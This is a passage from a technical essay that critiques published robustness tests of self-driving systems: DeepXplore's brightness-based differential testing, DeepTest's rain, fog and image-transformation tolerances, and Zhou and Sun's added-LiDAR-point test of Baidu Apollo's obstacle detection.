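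A rule based on direction alone would be very sensitive on straight roads. If one network steered 0.3 degrees to the left and another 0.3 degrees to the right, the rule would count a disagreement, although both angles are well within the typical error of these networks and no passenger would notice. Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues, in *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?*, used Udacity data to attack both steering networks that classify the direction and networks that predict a continuous angle. A tester who sorts angles into classes must at least define where "straight ahead" ends and a turn begins.

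The paper's only limit on darkness is that pixel values must stay between 0 and 255. As written, the loop for each seed ends only when the networks disagree. After 26 darkening steps of 10 levels each, any image is completely black, and each network then returns one fixed angle whatever the seed. If those fixed angles differ enough, the search can succeed even on a seed that all three networks handle well while the road is visible. Pei and colleagues do not report how much the driving images they counted differed from the seeds, so some may be as mild as the printed pair and others nearly black or white.

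One timing result suggests that many of the changes were small. When Pei and colleagues varied the step size from 0.01 to 100, the time to the first difference stayed between 0.50 and 0.55 seconds for the driving networks. For the photograph classifiers, it fell from 9.3 seconds at a step size of 0.01 to about 1 second at 10. If the driving search usually had to change the brightness a lot, small steps should have taken much longer. Perhaps the driving networks were already close to disagreeing on the seeds, which would fit a small threshold. A fixed start-up cost could also explain the half-second. Pei and colleagues do not explain the figures.

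### How disagreement relates to a broken invariance

DeepXplore's stopping rule is differential testing, which compares several networks' answers to the same image, whereas an invariance test compares one network's answers to two images. Testers had long used differential testing on ordinary software, such as compilers. If two compilers turn the same source code into programs that behave differently, at least one of the compilers probably has a bug.

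The two tests overlap because DeepXplore starts with seed inputs on which all the networks agree. If all three networks output "left" on the seed but disagree on the darker copy, at least one must have changed its output. So for a classifier, every saved input is one on which at least one network fails the invariance test, as long as the change in brightness doesn't change the correct answer.

For steering angles, the guarantee depends on the thresholds. Suppose two networks count as agreeing on the seed when their angles are at most $a$ apart, and as disagreeing on the new image when they are more than $b$ apart. Let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the changes in their two angles. Then

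$$b < |\Delta_1| + |\Delta_2| + a,$$

so at least one network changed its angle by more than $(b-a)/2$. If $a$ is 1 degree and $b$ is 11 degrees, that is a change of more than 5 degrees. If one threshold of 5 degrees serves both purposes, a gap of 4.9 degrees can grow to 5.1, and the guaranteed change is close to nothing. The input then says much more about a difference that was there from the start than about darkness.

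DeepXplore can also miss violations that a plain invariance test would report. If darkening an image makes all three networks switch from steering left to steering right, each one violates the invariance, but DeepXplore finds no disagreement and keeps searching.

### Errors that the networks share

Pei and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a mistake that all the networks make. They consider this a minor problem in practice, because developers mostly build and train their networks independently. If three networks each went wrong on 5% of darkened images and their errors were independent, all three would go wrong on about 1 image in 8,000.

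That argument applies poorly to Pei and colleagues' own driving networks. All three are versions of one design, and the team trained them on the same Udacity frames. If those frames include few dim roads, every network has the same gap in its training, and they could fail on the same images much more often.

Foretellix's *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* (2017) is a critique from a company that makes verification tools for automated driving, and it includes replies from the researchers. One objection is that if no developer thought to train a network on driving on the left, the networks may all fail there in the same way. Another is that ordinary errors may transfer between networks, since adversarial images that fool one network often fool others built for the same job. The researchers answered that some of the behaviours they found transferred between networks and many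 did not, and that differential testing aims at the ones that do not. That is a fair description of the method, but it also means that the method is least able to find the faults most common across a generation of driving networks.

The test looks for inputs on which networks disagree, so two identical copies of a bad network would always pass. Pei and colleagues measured this dependence on variety by training pairs of nearly identical digit classifiers and counting the steps to the first disagreement. When the training sets differed by 10,000 of 60,000 samples, the search took 257 steps on average. It took an average of 616 when they differed by 100 samples, and it found no disagreement within 1,000 steps when they differed by one.

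Two systems can also disagree when neither is wrong. Foretellix points out that a car may reasonably turn either left or right, and that two systems may differ slightly over when it is safe to begin a turn. Someone then has to go through the saved inputs by hand. *Arguing Machines* (2017) describes a system that runs a steering network alongside Tesla's Autopilot and, when the two differ by more than a threshold, alerts the human driver, who can take over. This use only requires disagreement to be a good reason to look at the road, whereas DeepXplore counts it as an error.

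Foretellix also asked about testing a single network. The researchers replied that one could extend adversarial testing to realistic changes such as lighting, but that the lack of labels would be a major problem, because an arbitrary change can alter the right answer. But a small change in brightness does not alter the right answer if the road is still visible, so an invariance test on one network is enough.

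### Why the counts are not failure rates

DeepXplore's search, like an attacker's, shows only that a failure exists, so 1,930 out of 2,000 does not mean that the network fails on 97% of darkened images. A seed on which the networks disagree at only one brightness level can count as much as a seed on which they disagree at every level. Pei and colleagues warn that the number of difference-inducing inputs is a poor measure of test quality for images, since anyone can make many more by slightly altering an existing one.

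A tester could instead measure a failure rate by darkening all 2,000 seed images by 20 levels and counting how often one network's steering angle changes by more than 5 degrees. That rate would apply only to that network, that amount of darkening and that kind of road, and it cannot be calculated from the published counts.

Under the lighting constraint, the search can vary only one number, the amount it adds to every pixel. That leaves about 50 brightness levels per seed in steps of 10, or about 500 in steps of 1, so a tester can try them all without gradients or a second network. The gradient is much more useful for the rectangles, which can go in many places and take many values.

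Pei and colleagues later took up this idea in their 2019 account of DeepXplore. They note that a local search cannot guarantee the absence of errors, because failing to find one may only mean that the search went in the wrong direction. For some transformations, however, the number of possible outputs is small enough to check every one. This shows exactly which brightness levels are safe for a given seed image, but not which are safe for the next frame of the road.

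### Subtracting a constant is not nightfall

DeepXplore darkens an image by subtracting the same amount from every pixel, so until pixels reach black it preserves contrast that real dimming would reduce. If a strip of road has a pixel value of 60 and its lane marking has a value of 180, subtracting 40 gives 20 and 140, and the gap is still 120. If the light fell by half and the pixel values fell in proportion, they would be 30 and 90, and the gap would shrink to 60. A network that passes this test may therefore still fail to follow the lane at dusk. The proportional fall is itself a simplification, because real cameras adjust their exposure and do not record light in strict proportion.

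At night, headlights also brighten the road nearby and leave the distance dark, and oncoming cars become points of glare. Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *Attribute-Controlled Traffic Data Augmentation Using Conditional Generative Models*, instead trained a generative model on traffic images labelled by time of day to produce versions of a scene at other times. The model can change different parts of an image in different ways, but the tester then has to check that it has not moved the road. A constant shift in brightness doesn't require this check, at least while the shift is small.

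This objection applies less to the guardrail pair than to the counts, because a slight loss of brightness need not represent night. A passing cloud or a different exposure setting can also make a picture a little darker, and neither should make a steering network reverse its decision. In the 2019 account, Pei and colleagues concede that their transformations do not capture all real-world distortions, and they describe realistic shadows from other objects as an open problem.

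In *Paper Summary* (2017), computer scientist Murat Demirbas doubted that one misread image would matter much, since the neighbouring frames or a simple rule against sharp steering could make up for it. Yinzhi Cao, one of DeepXplore's creators, pointed out in a 2018 reply that a lighting change can persist, so the neighbouring frames would be darker too. But DeepXplore searched for a separate brightness shift for each seed image, and the published driving counts come from single images, so they don't show whether one fixed shift would keep a network turning the wrong way throughout a bend.

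## Rain, fog and camera changes: the tests by Tian and colleagues

Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) came closer than Pei and colleagues to measuring how one fixed change affects a network's predictions over many frames. Their tool, DeepTest, applies changes of a set strength to recorded road images, such as raising the brightness by 20 levels. It needs only one network because it compares each prediction with the human driver's steering angle for the original frame.

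### Three entries from the Udacity challenge

The networks came from a public competition in which Udacity asked teams to predict steering angles from camera images. Rambo finished second, Chauffeur third and Epoch sixth. Tian and colleagues chose these three because their code used Keras, the software library that DeepTest supports. They trained Epoch themselves, following its makers' instructions, because no trained version was public.

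| Network | Input | Design | Published error on unchanged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | Differences between three successive frames | Three convolutional networks with merged outputs | 0.05 |
| Chauffeur | Features from 100 successive frames | A convolutional network, then a recurrent one | 0.06 |
| Epoch | One frame | One convolutional network | 0.10 |

Chauffeur uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier frames, so altering a single frame would barely affect its predictions. The code released with *DeepTest* alters the preceding 100 frames in the same way before it records any predictions. Chauffeur's results therefore come from a continuously altered drive, which partly answers Demirbas's objection that neighbouring frames could make up for one misread image.

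### Nine changes to the image

Seven of the nine changes come from a standard image-processing library, and the team tried ten settings of each. In the table, $v$ is the value of a pixel and $(x, y)$ is its position.

| Change | Effect | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | $v$ becomes $v + \beta$ | $\beta$ from 10 to 100 |
| Contrast | $v$ becomes $\alpha v$ | $\alpha$ from 1.2 to 3.0 |
| Translation | $(x, y)$ moves to $(x + t,\; y + t)$ | $t$ from 10 to 100 pixels |
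| Scaling | $(x, y)$ moves to $(sx,\; sy)$ | $s$ from 1.5 to 6 |
| Horizontal shear | $(x, y)$ moves to $(x + ky,\; y)$ | $k$ from −1.0 to −0.1 |
| Rotation | The picture turns about its centre | 3 to 30 degrees |
| Blur | $v$ becomes an average or median of nearby pixels | Ten filters, 3 to 9 pixels wide |

Translation, scaling, shear and rotation are affine transformations, which keep straight lines straight. A matrix with two rows and three columns describes each of them:

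$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} a & b & t_x \\ c & d & t_y \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a translation, $a = d = 1$ and $b = c = 0$, so only the last column has any effect. For a rotation by an angle $q$, with the centre of the picture as the origin, $a = d = \cos q$, $b = -\sin q$, $c = \sin q$ and the last column is zero. The simplest blur replaces each pixel with the mean of the $k \times k$ square around it.

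To simulate rain and fog, the team layered several Adobe Photoshop filters over each image, following online tutorials for photographers. The paper does not report the strength of either effect, in metres of visibility or any other unit.

All ten brightness settings make the image brighter, so this part of the study contains no darkened roads. The strongest brightness and contrast settings also destroy detail, and could erase a white line on pale concrete. Pixel values cannot exceed 255, so adding 100 turns everything above 155 white, and a contrast factor of 3 does the same to everything above 85.

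Some of the changes barely alter the images the networks receive. In the released code, scaling enlarges the whole image without cropping it, but Chauffeur and Rambo then shrink every image to a fixed size, which undoes the enlargement. Epoch first cuts off the top 200 rows. On an image enlarged six times, those rows cover only as much of the scene as 33 rows of the original, so Epoch receives extra sky rather than a closer view of the road. This is consistent with the published results, in which only Epoch has scaling errors.

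Chauffeur's code also equalises brightness, which depends on how the pixels rank from dark to light. Adding the same amount to every pixel doesn't change that ranking unless some pixels are clipped at 255. Yet Chauffeur has 97 brightness errors, the most of the three networks. Clipping may explain some of them. Another possible cause is that the Chauffeur script passes one number to the library's addition function, which may add it to only one of the three colour channels and so tint the image instead of brightening it evenly. The Epoch script adds the number to each channel separately.

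### A tolerance based on the network's own error

The strictest relation would require exactly the same steering angle before and after a change. Tian and colleagues rejected it because a car can safely tolerate small variations, so the rule would raise many false alarms. Instead, they allowed errors in proportion to those the network already makes. Write $y_i$ for the human driver's angle for frame $x_i$, and MSE for the network's mean squared error on the unchanged frames. The changed frame $t(x_i)$ passes if

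$$\bigl(y_i - f(t(x_i))\bigr)^2 \le \lambda\,\text{MSE}.$$

The tester chooses $\lambda$. The square root of the right-hand side is the largest accepted gap between the network's angle and the driver's. According to the paper, angles are scaled so that 1 stands for 25 degrees, the furthest the front wheels can turn. With $\lambda = 5$ and Chauffeur's error of 0.06, the largest accepted gap is $\sqrt{0.3} \approx 0.55$, or 13.7 degrees, which is more than half of that maximum.

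This relation differs from the basic invariance test because the prediction on the unchanged frame, $f(x_i)$, affects the result only through the average. One advantage is that a violation means the prediction on the changed image is at fault, as long as the driver's angle is still right for that image.

But a violation can come mostly from an error the network already made on the original frame. Suppose the driver steered at 2 degrees, and Chauffeur outputs 15 degrees on the clear frame and 16.5 on the foggy one. Fog moved the output by only 1.5 degrees, yet the pair counts as a violation because 16.5 is 14.5 degrees from the driver's angle. The test can also miss a large change. If the driver steered straight ahead and the network swings from 12 degrees left to 12 degrees right, both outputs are within the tolerance and the pair passes.

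Some unchanged frames would also break the relation. If a network's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, about 2.5% of unchanged frames have a squared error above 5 times the average, and about 32% have one above the average. Tian and colleagues provide some evidence that most of their violations don't come from errors the networks already made on the unchanged frames. For the simple changes, they report a mean squared error of 0.41 on the violating images but 0.035 on the originals, which is lower than any of the three networks' overall errors. A cleaner count would include only frames that pass before the change and fail after it.

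### Mean squared error or its square root?

The published mean squared errors may actually be root mean squared errors. Udacity ranked entries by root mean squared error, and the winning entry scored about 0.05. If the 0.06 reported for Rambo, the runner-up, were a mean squared error, its root would be about 0.24, nearly five times the winner's score, which is hard to believe for a second-place entry. The code released with *DeepTest* also suggests a labeling error, because its evaluation function takes the square root and then prints the result under the name "mse".

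The tolerance depends heavily on which kind of error the published number $m$ is. At $\lambda = 5$, the tolerance is $\sqrt{5m}$ if $m$ is a mean squared error, and $\sqrt{5}\,m$ if $m$ is a root mean squared error that the team squared before use.

| Network | Published error $m$ | Tolerance $\sqrt{5m}$ | Tolerance $\sqrt{5}\,m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | 0.05 | 12.5° | 2.8° |
| Chauffeur | 0.06 | 13.7° | 3.4° |
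| Epoch | 0.10 | 17.7° | 5.6° |

The team may also have put the root mean squared error into the formula without squaring it. The wider tolerances would then apply, but describing them as $\lambda = 5$ would be misleading, because Chauffeur's limit of 0.3 would be 83 times its true mean squared error of 0.0036. The released scripts record the networks' predictions but do not include the step that counted violations, so they do not show which version the team used.

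The unit is uncertain too. The paper describes the angle of the front wheels divided by 25 degrees, but the released code copies the car's steering-wheel reading into the label file for the main test drive without dividing it. In their 2025 study, Liang and colleagues train Epoch on Udacity and other data with steering labels in radians. If the readings in the label file are also in radians, 0.55 means 31 degrees at the steering wheel. A steering wheel typically turns about 15 times as far as the front wheels, so the front wheels would turn only about 2 degrees.

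### Setting the tolerance from the car's path

A tester can avoid depending on the network's accuracy by working out how far a steering error moves the car. If the front wheels are off by a small angle $\delta$ (in radians) for $T$ seconds, a car with wheelbase $L$ travelling at speed $v$ ends up about

$$\frac{v^2 T^2 \delta}{2L}$$

to one side of its intended path. Take a wheelbase of 2.8 metres. At 10 metres per second (36 km/h), an error of 13.7 degrees moves the car more than 4 metres sideways within a second, which is wider than a normal lane. An error of 2 degrees moves it about 60 centimetres. The same tolerance on paper can therefore be dangerously loose or fairly reasonable, depending on the unit.

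The formula also shows that one angle cannot suit every speed. If the tester allows 30 centimetres of drift in one second, the permitted error is nearly 4 degrees at 18 km/h but only about 0.15 degrees at 90 km/h. These figures are a starting point for setting a tolerance, but they don't predict the car's actual drift, because a moving car would correct some of it from later frames.

Liang and colleagues take the median of the predictions over the frames of a test case, so that one stray frame doesn't decide the result. The median suits a lasting change such as fog, but it would hide a brief swerve. For relations in which the car should turn, they require the steering to fall within an expected range of directions.

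### The counts

Tian and colleagues report 6,339 erroneous behaviours at $\lambda = 5$. For the seven simple changes, the count includes only settings that passed a filter with a threshold of 0.03 (explained below). The guided search looks for further changes, including combinations, that activate new units in the network.

| Source of the changed images | Rambo | Chauffeur | Epoch | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
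| Simple changes | 49 | 152 | 129 | 330 |
| Fog | 4,112 | 201 | 135 | 4,448 |
| Rain | 27 | 650 | 64 | 741 |
| Guided search | 666 | 89 | 65 | 820 |
| Total | 4,854 | 1,092 | 393 | 6,339 |

The paper's running text swaps the totals for fog and rain, but the counts for the individual networks add up to the figures shown here. Rambo made nearly two thirds of all the errors in fog alone, but it had the fewest errors in rain. The team does not explain why. One possible reason is that Rambo's input is the differences between successive frames, which fog shrinks by reducing contrast.

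The choice of $\lambda$ changes both the size of the problem and its apparent source.

| $\lambda$ | Simple changes | Fog | Rain | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23,391 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 5 | 330 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

At $\lambda = 1$, the simple changes account for most of the errors. At $\lambda = 10$, the errors from simple changes have almost disappeared and rain errors have fallen by 99%, but nearly a third of the fog errors remain. The fog result is therefore much less sensitive to the tolerance than the rain result. The paper presents $\lambda$ as a way to balance false alarms against missed errors, but gives no safety argument for setting it to 5 rather than 3 or 8.

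### Errors out of how many images?

For the simple changes, 1,000 frames at 70 settings give 70,000 images per network, or 210,000 in all. The 330 errors are 0.16% of that total. The true rate among the remaining images is higher because the filter removed some settings, though the paper does not report how many.

The 1,000 frames may also be less varied than a random sample. The paper describes a random selection, but the released code takes 1,000 consecutive frames of one drive for Chauffeur and every fifth frame from a longer stretch of the same drive for Epoch. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so one difficult bend could produce dozens of errors. If the tests used this code, Chauffeur's 97 brightness errors and Epoch's 32 also came from partly different pieces of road.

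The paper doesn't give the number of foggy or rainy images. Rambo failed on 4,112 foggy images, so it must have been tested on at least that many. If Epoch was tested on the same images, its 135 errors are at most 3.3% of them. Rambo's failure rate would be 73% if the team made one foggy copy of each of the 5,614 frames in Udacity's test set, but the paper doesn't state whether the team did this.

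Only the guided search has clear totals. It produced 864 images for Rambo, 254 for Chauffeur and 221 for Epoch. Based on these totals, the error rates are 77%, 35% and 29%, respectively. The search kept images because they activated new units, so they are not a representative sample of altered road images.

### False positives

Tian and colleagues checked the reported errors by eye and found 130 in which they considered the network's output safe. That is about 2% of the total, but the share is below 1% for fog, about 8% for the simple changes, and 11 out of 27 for Rambo in rain.

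Tian and colleagues call the check subjective and approximate, although all four reviewed the images and agreed on the false positives. They were also judging a tool they had built, and because they inspected only the reported errors, they could not find any that fell within the 13.7-degree tolerance.

### The least accurate network has the fewest errors

Epoch has the largest error on unchanged frames but only 393 violations, against 1,092 for Chauffeur and 4,854 for Rambo. This is partly because the relation gives a network more tolerance when its error on unchanged frames is larger. It allows Epoch to differ from the driver's angle by up to 17.7 degrees, but Rambo by only 12.5. A developer could therefore lower a network's count just by making it less accurate on unchanged frames.

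The published totals allow Rambo and Epoch to be compared at the same tolerance. If the team used the published errors directly in the formula, Rambo's tolerance at $\lambda = 10$ equals Epoch's at $\lambda = 5$, because $10 \times 0.05 = 5 \times 0.10$. At $\lambda = 10$ the three networks together have 2,801 fog errors. A larger $\lambda$ widens the tolerance, so Chauffeur and Epoch can have no more than the 201 and 135 they had at $\lambda = 5$. At least 2,465 of the errors are therefore Rambo's, compared with Epoch's 135 at the same tolerance. Rambo's narrower tolerance does not explain its poor result in fog, unless it received many times more foggy images than Epoch.

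For rain, by contrast, much of the apparent difference between Chauffeur and Epoch comes from the tolerance. At $\lambda = 5$, Chauffeur has 650 rain errors and Epoch has 64. Chauffeur would need a $\lambda$ of about 8.3 to have the same tolerance as Epoch. At $\lambda = 8$, all three networks together have only 174 rain errors, so with equal tolerances Chauffeur would have at most 174.

### A filter that can hide the worst failures

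Some of the simple changes are too strong to leave the right answer alone. Tian and colleagues give the example of a 30-degree rotation, after which the correct angle depends on what the image contains. To remove such cases, they keep a setting only if

$$\bigl|\text{MSE}_{\text{changed}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{original}}\bigr| \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how much the average error may change, and it is separate from the tolerance on a single output. The reported count is for $\varepsilon = 0.03$.

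The average error, measured against the old labels, rises both when the right answer has changed and when the network handles the altered image badly, and the filter cannot distinguish the two. Suppose a network has a mean squared error of 0.06, and a certain brightness setting makes it miss by 0.6, or 15 degrees on the paper's scale, in some of 1,000 frames while its average error on the rest stays the same. If it misses in 5% of frames, the average error rises to 0.075, the setting passes the filter, and the test reports at least 50 errors. If it misses in 15%, the average rises to 0.105, so the filter discards the setting and the test reports no errors, as it would for a network that failed on every frame.

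The team did not apply the filter to fog or rain, reasoning that neither should change the steering angle. The filter would probably have removed the team's largest finding. By the published formula, each of Rambo's 4,112 fog errors has a squared gap above 0.25, so the squared gaps total more than 1,028. To keep the average squared gap within 0.03 of Rambo's 0.05, the team would have had to test at least 12,850 foggy images on Rambo alone.

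A better filter would use information from outside the network. People could mark the strongest rotation or blur at which they can still choose a steering angle with confidence, and the tester could apply that limit to all three networks.

### When a shifted image means a shifted car

Shifting the image raises a different problem, because the correct steering angle may change even when the road is clearly visible. DeepTest moves the image right and down, as if the car had drifted left or were pointing left, and a driver in that position should steer right.

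Nvidia trained DAVE-2 on this principle. Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, explain that a network trained only on a human driver's frames doesn't learn to recover from mistakes, so the car slowly drifts off the road. They added images of the car away from the lane centre or at an angle to the road. Some came from cameras mounted to the left and right, and software simulated the others. For each of these images, they replaced the driver's steering command with one that would return the car to the desired position and heading in two seconds.

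*The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes the follow-up project, which also paired shifted views with corrective steering. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) lists blur, brightness and noise among the standard ways to vary training images, but notes that shifted and rotated images need commands that correct the deviation. DeepTest therefore keeps the old label for translated images where Nvidia would have used a new one.

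How much the correct steering angle changes depends on the camera. If the image is 640 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, moving it by 50 pixels looks like turning the car about 5 degrees away from the road. The front wheels must first turn by about 3 degrees to bring the car smoothly back to its line and heading in two seconds at 36 km/h. That is well within a tolerance of 13.7 degrees, so a correct response would not normally count as an error. But it would use up nearly all of the narrower 3.4-degree tolerance, and an ordinary prediction error on top of it could cause a violation.

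The paper's examples show how hard it is to tell errors from false positives. One of its erroneous behaviours comes from a shift of 40 pixels each way, while one of its false positives comes from a shift of 50.

The word "rotation" covers two different changes. Bojarski and colleagues rotate the car's heading, which changes the correct steering command. DeepTest rotates the picture about its centre, as if the camera had tilted to one side on its mount. The road still bends the same way, so it is plausible that a small tilt should not change the steering command. *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition* (2019) also rotates training images this way, on the grounds that a model should not depend on the camera's orientation.

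Less than a third of the reported errors from simple changes depend on this dispute. Translation accounts for 56 of the 330, and shear, scaling and rotation together account for another 46. The dispute affects the guided search more. In the released Chauffeur script, the search can shift an image by up to 50 pixels or rotate it by up to 30 degrees, and Tian and colleagues give a 30-degree rotation as an example where the right answer is unclear. None of the search's 820 errors went through the filter.

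## Stray laser points: Zhou and Sun's test of Baidu Apollo

In *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, Zhou and Sun (2019) tested Apollo, the open-source driving software that the Chinese company Baidu uses in its own self-driving vehicles, whereas Tian and colleagues tested entries from a competition. Zhou and Sun added a few false readings to the data from a laser sensor and checked whether Apollo still reported as many obstacles on the road. Their article also describes Tian and colleagues' findings on weather and lighting, but Zhou and Sun's experiment involved neither.

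### From laser points to a list of obstacles

The data came from a Velodyne HDL-64E, a LiDAR unit that can sit on a car's roof. It sends out laser pulses in every direction and measures the distance to whatever they hit, up to 120 metres away. One sweep produces a frame, or point cloud, of more than 100,000 points. Each point has three coordinates and an intensity, which is the strength of the returning light.

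Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, a page of the software's documentation, describes five stages that turn these frames into a list of obstacles.

1. The region-of-interest filter looks up each point on a detailed map and marks whether it lies in the drivable area, which consists of road surfaces and junctions.
2. The segmentation network divides the ground around the car into 512 by 512 cells, each about 23 centimetres wide. It receives eight numbers for each cell, such as the number of points in it and the height of the highest one. It predicts whether the cell belongs to an obstacle and where that obstacle's centre lies. The software then joins cells that belong together into clusters, and drops any cluster with very low confidence or fewer than three points.
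3. The box builder draws a box around each cluster and estimates which way the obstacle is facing.
4. The tracker matches the boxes to obstacles from earlier frames and estimates their speed.
5. The last stage smooths each obstacle's type over time, so that a cyclist does not become a pedestrian for a single frame.

Apollo then combines the result with radar data. Zhou and Sun tested only the first three stages, which they considered the most critical, so their results apply to single frames before any tracking.

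### Extra points must not remove an obstacle

The documented purpose of the filter is to remove background points, such as those from buildings and trees. If it works, a few extra points outside the drivable area should not affect the obstacles inside it. Let $A$ be a recorded frame and $A'$ the same frame with a small number of random points added outside the drivable area. Let $O$ and $O'$ be the sets of obstacles that Apollo reports for them. Zhou and Sun require that

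$$O \subseteq O'.$$

Every obstacle in the original result must also appear in the new one. Zhou and Sun give the example of a small insect 100 metres away, which should not stop the car from detecting a pedestrian in front of the car. The documentation would even justify requiring the two sets of obstacles to be identical ($O = O'$), because points that the filter has removed should not create obstacles either. The one-sided relation checks only for lost obstacles, which are often a more dangerous error than phantom ones.

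To check the relation in full, a program has to match the boxes in $O$ with those in $O'$, since the same car may get a slightly different box in each run. To keep the implementation simple, Zhou and Sun compared only the number of obstacles. If $O \subseteq O'$, then $|O| \le |O'|$, so a lower number in the second run proves a violation.

Apollo can violate the relation even when it reports the same number of obstacles in both frames. Suppose it reports eight obstacles in the original frame, then misses one of them, a pedestrian, in the altered frame but reports a car that is not there. The number is still eight, so the pair passes. The true number of violations is therefore at least as high as the published one.

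A lower number can also look worse than it is. Two people walking side by side may form two clusters in the first run and one larger cluster in the second. The number falls by one, but the car still detects an obstacle in the same place. A tester could handle both cases by matching boxes between runs by how much they overlap, then looking for places where the first run has a box and the second has none.

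### Violations with 10, 100 and 1,000 extra points

Zhou and Sun used a demonstration recording that Baidu's engineers had made on the morning of 6 September 2017. For each of three series, they drew 1,000 frames at random and added 10, 100 or 1,000 points to each frame. They chose each point's height at random between the lowest and highest points in the frame, and its intensity in a similar way.

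| Points added | Share of a 100,000-point frame | Pairs in which the number of obstacles fell | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 27 of 1,000 (2.7%) | 1.9% to 3.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 121 of 1,000 (12.1%) | 10.2% to 14.3% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 335 of 1,000 (33.5%) | 30.6% to 36.5% |

Zhou and Sun do not give confidence intervals. The ones in the table use Wilson's formula, which works well for small proportions:

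$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2N} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N} + \dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{N}}.$$

For the first row, $\hat p = 0.027$, $N = 1{,}000$ and $z = 1.96$, which gives $0.0288 \pm 0.0102$.

The formula assumes that the frames are independent, but the sensor produces roughly ten per second, so neighbouring frames from one drive show almost the same scene. If every ten frames counted as only one independent observation, the interval for the first row would widen to between 0.9% and 8.0%. That interval would still apply only to the kind of traffic Baidu's engineers encountered that morning.

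Violations occurred for all four of Apollo's obstacle types: cars, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown objects. Cars had the highest rate, followed by pedestrians. In some cases Apollo may have relabelled an obstacle rather than missed it, since relabelling a pedestrian as a cyclist also lowers the number of pedestrians. Zhou and Sun print two examples of obstacles that disappeared. In one, adding 1,000 points made Apollo miss three cars, and in the other, adding only 10 made it miss a pedestrian.

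The violation rate rises with the number of points, but more slowly than it would if each point had the same independent chance of removing an obstacle. In that case, a rate of 2.7% for 10 points would imply about 24% for 100 points and 93% for 1,000. One possible explanation is that a minority of frames contain an obstacle that Apollo barely detects and that a small disturbance can make it miss. Larger numbers of points may also create phantom obstacles, which would offset some of the losses in a test that counts obstacles.

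### Whether the car would have missed anything

The 2.7% in the first result is a share of frames. Zhou and Sun overstate it when they describe it as the probability that the car fails to detect an obstacle on the roadway. A frame can contain many obstacles, so the chance of missing any particular pedestrian could be much lower.

The recording also had no labels showing what was really on the road, so some of the obstacles Apollo detected in the original frame may not have existed. When one of those disappears, the second result is the better one, and the pair still reveals an error, but it is a false obstacle rather than a missed one. Only Apollo's output identifies the missing pedestrian in the printed example as a pedestrian. Video of the same moment could show whether an obstacle was there in individual cases.

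Apollo may keep track of a real obstacle even if it goes undetected in one frame. According to Apollo's documentation, the tracker deletes an obstacle's track when it no longer persists, and the later combination with radar retains an obstacle as long as at least one sensor still supports it. One lost frame lasts about a tenth of a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres.

The risk depends heavily on whether an obstacle is lost in several frames in a row. If an obstacle had a 2.7% chance of disappearing in each frame, independently of the others, it would disappear in three given successive frames about once in 50,000 times. But an obstacle that is hard to detect in one frame is probably hard to detect in the next. Dauwels (2023) used simulated detection errors to show that two systems can each detect an object half of the time and still carry very different risks, and that the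 longest unbroken gap is more relevant to safety than the overall detection rate. Zhou and Sun drew separate frames at random, so their test could not measure these gaps.

### The missing repeat run

The violations might also have occurred without the added points, because some detection software gives different results when it runs twice on the same input. Parallel processors, for example, may add numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting tiny rounding difference can push an obstacle's score below a threshold.

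Zhou and Sun ran each of the 3,000 original frames and 3,000 altered frames once, for a total of 6,000 runs, so the experiment included no repeat runs to compare.

Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, found that this kind of variation depends on the model. They ran five detectors, including the segmentation network from Apollo 5.5, five times each on the same data. PointPillar gave identical results each time, while the number of obstacles PointRCNN detected over the whole dataset differed by between four and seven. They give no such figure for Apollo, but their results table reports medians of the five runs only for Apollo and PointRCNN, which suggests that Apollo's results varied too.

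Random variation cannot explain most of Zhou and Sun's violations, because it should affect all three series equally. If it caused every violation in the 10-point series, the rate of random violations would be about 2.7%, or 3.9% at the top of the confidence interval. That would still leave at least 8 percentage points of the 100-point result and nearly 30 of the 1,000-point result unexplained. Their most striking claim, that 10 points can make Apollo lose an obstacle, does need the control. Running the 3,000 original frames a second time would take about 23 minutes at the 0.46 seconds per frame that Pham and colleagues report for Apollo on their computer.

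### Baidu's reply and a likely cause

Zhou and Sun reported the problem on 10 March 2018, as issue 3341 on Apollo's public list of bugs. Apollo's perception team confirmed the error on 19 March, writing "It might happen", and suggested further training on altered copies of the data. In the reply, as Zhou and Sun quote it, the team does not explain why points off the road should matter.

A likely explanation is a setting named "use_full_cloud", which Apollo's documentation lists as on by default. When it is on, Apollo uses every point in the original frame to calculate the eight numbers for each cell, although the documentation's main text describes the segmentation network as receiving only points inside the drivable area. With the setting on, a stray point above a flower bed would reach the network even though the filter had marked it as outside that area.

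The network's design would spread the effect to other cells. It repeatedly shrinks the grid and then enlarges it again, so its prediction for a cell on the road also depends on the cells around it. A small change in that prediction can make Apollo miss an obstacle, because Apollo discards cells with an obstacle probability below 0.5 and clusters with an average confidence below 0.1. Pham and colleagues use the same kind of threshold to explain why removing only a point or two changed Apollo's results.

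This explanation is an inference, since neither Baidu's quoted reply nor Zhou and Sun's article mentions the setting. A tester could check it by repeating the experiment with the setting off. The added points would then never reach the network, so the violations should disappear. Any that remained would have to come from random variation or a fault in the filter.

If the explanation is right, the filter worked as coded, and the weakness lies in a network that reacts too strongly to distant points. The relation is still valid, because a driver needs to know about the pedestrian however the software is built. It is less clear how far the result applies to Baidu's own cars. The documentation describes the supplied model as a sample for experiments only, so the cars may have used a differently trained network.

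### What happened in the Uber crash

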